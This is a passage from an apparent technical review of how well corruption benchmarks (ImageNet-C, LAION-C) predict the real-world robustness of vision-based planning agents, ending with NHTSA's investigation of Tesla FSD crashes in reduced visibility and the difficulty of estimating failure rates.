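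Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues replied in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021). They collected paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's objects, and found that training on artificially altered images did improve accuracy on some natural changes, including these. The same methods didn't help with others, such as photographs from different parts of the world. This is compatible with the earlier results, since particular methods can help with particular changes even when the average relationship is weak. It makes sense that training a network to rely less on texture would help it recognise paintings but not unfamiliar kinds of shopfront.

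Both studies used kinds of classifier that designers have since largely replaced, and neither involved a planner. For planning agents, it remains mostly untested whether results on synthetic damage hold for natural damage. Lee and colleagues tested a small part of this when they switched off the lights around a real robot arm. For the junction, researchers could make a modest start with a few hundred photographs of traffic lights in real snow and fog. They could add these to the existing simulator as a fourth set of images, keep the same policy and reference agents, and compare the return with the one under synthetic snow.

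### When the damage is no longer new

ImageNet-C was once a fair test of unfamiliar damage, because a network trained only on ImageNet had seen few images with heavy noise or blur. Many current networks learn from hundreds of millions of web images, many of which are blurred, noisy or badly compressed. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *LAION-C* that a high score on ImageNet-C may show only that a network has seen such damage before. They also recount an earlier finding by Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) that some training methods did well on ImageNet-C only because they altered images in ways that resembled the test.

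Li and colleagues designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, another covers it with stickers, and a third cuts it into bent vertical lines. Each distortion is applied at five strengths, and the full set has more than 130,000 images in 16 broad classes. They tested 58 networks on the set, and 19 people sorted a sample of the images in a laboratory.

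Three kinds of evidence suggest that the new distortions are less familiar to the networks than those in ImageNet-C. A search of LAION, a public collection of web images, easily turned up pictures that resembled the ones in ImageNet-C. A standard statistical distance between sets of images put LAION about 70 from the new set and about 40 from ImageNet-C. The networks also scored much lower on the new set, but this is weaker evidence than the other two, since a distortion can be hard simply because it removes information a network needs.

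Li and colleagues further trained one large web-trained network on images with the same six distortions to check how much information the images still contained.

| Distortion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Uneven brightness | 88.2% | 97.8% |
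| No distortion | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Training raised average accuracy on the six distortions from about 57 to 88 per cent, so most of the errors had come from unfamiliarity and not from missing information. The accuracy before training is also somewhat encouraging, because a network that had probably never seen such images still got more than half of them right, when guessing would give about 6 per cent. The best networks in the study matched or beat the best of the 19 people on most of the distortions, which would have been surprising in 2018. Web-trained networks seem to handle some very odd images, although their scores on ordinary blur are poor evidence of this.

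DINOv2, the encoder in several of the world-model and navigation studies, was trained on a very large collection of web images. If a planner with DINOv2 does well under blur, the encoder may already have been trained on many blurred images. The user still benefits, since real cameras blur too, but the result is weaker evidence about how the planner would handle damage that web images don't contain. The classifiers of Schäfers and colleagues were pretrained on ImageNet alone, so heavy salt-and-pepper noise was probably quite new to them. Adding one deliberately strange distortion to a test would take little work and would help to distinguish robustness to familiar corruptions from robustness to new ones.

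### New classes and new tasks

Li and colleagues describe their distortions as changing the distribution of images, $P(X)$, but not the relation between an image and its label, $P(Y\mid X)$. In a POMDP, visual corruption likewise changes only the camera's observation probabilities, $O_v$. The set of states, the transition probabilities $T$ and the rewards stay the same, and so does the best policy for an agent that knows the true state.

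A corruption test changes the images but keeps the states and the transition function $T$ fixed. A new place can change either, as when a flashing traffic light adds a state or an unfamiliar block changes $T$. A good corruption score is therefore not evidence that the planner's model will suit a new place. The experiments show that handling corrupted images and handling new situations are separate abilities. DINO-WM failed most Push-T episodes with clean images when the starting positions and goals were unfamiliar, and Visual Tree Search steered round new traps for reasons mostly unrelated to its vision.

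A corruption test may not cover even a change that looks tiny, such as the switch to new goal objects, which shifted a house's colours by only about one grey level.

When an image belongs to a new class, the agent should recognise that none of the known classes fits. Adding an "unknown" state would let the planner respond, for example by stopping or asking for help, but the planner would also need to estimate what each action would lead to from that state.

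### What corruption tests do well

Corruption tests are still useful despite these limits. A program can turn one set of labelled photographs into dozens of corrupted sets in a few hours, the original labels still apply, and anyone with the program can repeat the test on later agents. To do the same with real snow, researchers would have to wait for it, photograph enough traffic lights, and label them from pictures that are hard to read. They would then have to work out whether a low score came from the snow or from the junctions they happened to visit.

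Controlled tests also make it possible to find the cause of a failure. Schäfers and colleagues ran the same agents with different ways of scoring uncertainty and saw which one kept the car from crossing on red. Jiang and colleagues damaged only the depth images and found a weakness in VLFM that didn't show up with damaged colour images. A few photographs from a failed delivery would be unlikely to reveal either finding.

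One clear failure in such a test is enough to refute the claim that an agent can cope with fog of the tested kind, but success supports only a limited claim. If an agent runs 1,000 episodes without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, and that bound applies only to conditions like those in the test. A failure can also be misleading if no real camera produces the corruption that caused it. The practical importance of a failure depends on how often the corruption occurs, which can't be measured in a simulator.

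### Glare, fog and dust on the road

Camera images also degrade on public roads, in ways that no researcher designed. In October 2024, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry (PE24031) into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) after four reports of crashes in poor visibility. FSD drives the car while a person supervises, and it relies on cameras alone to detect the road and other vehicles. Tesla doesn't publish its design in enough detail to compare it closely with the planning agents above, but FSD must also act on images that may be unreliable.

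When Tesla began to drop radar in 2021, it added a "degradation detection system", which is supposed to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. It serves a similar purpose to the uncertainty threshold in PBP-HSVI, which determines when the planner stops relying on an image. But PBP-HSVI can fall back on its belief and wait, while FSD has to rely on the driver, who may need several seconds to react.

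NHTSA closed the first stage on 18 March 2026 with a list of nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found additional crashes in Tesla's answers, in which FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

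On the same day, NHTSA opened a more detailed investigation, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. In its opening notice, the agency criticises the detector "both as originally deployed and later updated". It is also examining six more incidents. According to Electrek (2026), this type of investigation, called an engineering analysis, is the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall.

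The Star's *US agency deepens probe into Tesla self-driving technology* (2026) reports, citing the agency, that Tesla says FSD is designed to detect visibility problems and alert the driver. Tesla began work on an update to the detector in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. By its own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla has also said that "direct photon-counting", a new way of processing camera signals, eliminates the loss of vision from glare. Outsiders can't easily check these claims, because Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asked the agency to keep the marked parts of its first answers private, arguing that they would help competitors.

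In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests. One concerns an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The title alone doesn't show what the document concludes. On 6 August, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the requests, including the one about this document.

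These crashes differ from the salt-and-pepper tests mainly in how long the damage lasts. A car driving towards a low sun gets the same glare in every frame. If its network mistakes the washed-out part of the picture for empty road, it will probably make the same mistake in the next 50 frames, as with the smeared lens. The car also can't wait for a better image as the simulated one does, because at 100 kilometres an hour it covers about 28 metres each second.

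An agent can plan around damage, by slowing down or relying on another sensor, only if it detects the damage, so the detector needs its own test and error rates. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how often Tesla's detector was right, how often it missed poor visibility, how often it gave a false alarm, and how many examples of fog, glare and dust its training data contained. It also asks what Tesla changed to reduce false alarms and needless braking, and why an update in 2024 turned one of the alerts from red to yellow and removed its chime. Frequent alarms annoy drivers, but a detector that rarely raises them will miss real danger. Schäfers and colleagues faced the same trade-off when they chose a threshold, but they could measure both sides of it in a simulator.

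It would be a mistake to turn the nine crashes into a failure rate. The rate would be

$$\frac{\text{crashes in poor visibility with FSD engaged}}{\text{miles driven in poor visibility with FSD engaged}}$$

and the public record doesn't contain the lower number. Nine crashes in 10 million such miles would be 0.9 per million miles, while nine in a billion would be 0.009. The upper number is uncertain as well. Tesla described gaps in its data and labelling that, in the agency's view, could have led to under-reporting. Even with a complete count and a known mileage, nine events are so few that chance alone could put the true rate at about half or twice the estimate.

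The monthly mileage requested in the July letter, split by driving mode, including FSD and manual driving, would help. But the letter doesn't request a split by visibility, so someone would still have to estimate how many of the miles were in fog or glare. Large totals can't replace that figure. In a post that NHTSA lists among the public statements, Tesla says that its global fleet covers half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that FSD can therefore react safely to any strange situation, however rare. Most of those miles presumably involved no fog, and many involved no FSD. Judging whether FSD is better or worse than a person in these conditions would also require the crash rate of people who drive through the same glare and dust without it.

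The agency doesn't need a failure rate to investigate a defect, because a handful of crashes can show that a detector misses common conditions. A corruption test could supply part of what the crash reports lack, since the experimenter knows how many damaged images the system received and how many it flagged. The test would have to use glare and dust that persist from frame to frame, and measure how many seconds of warning the driver gets.
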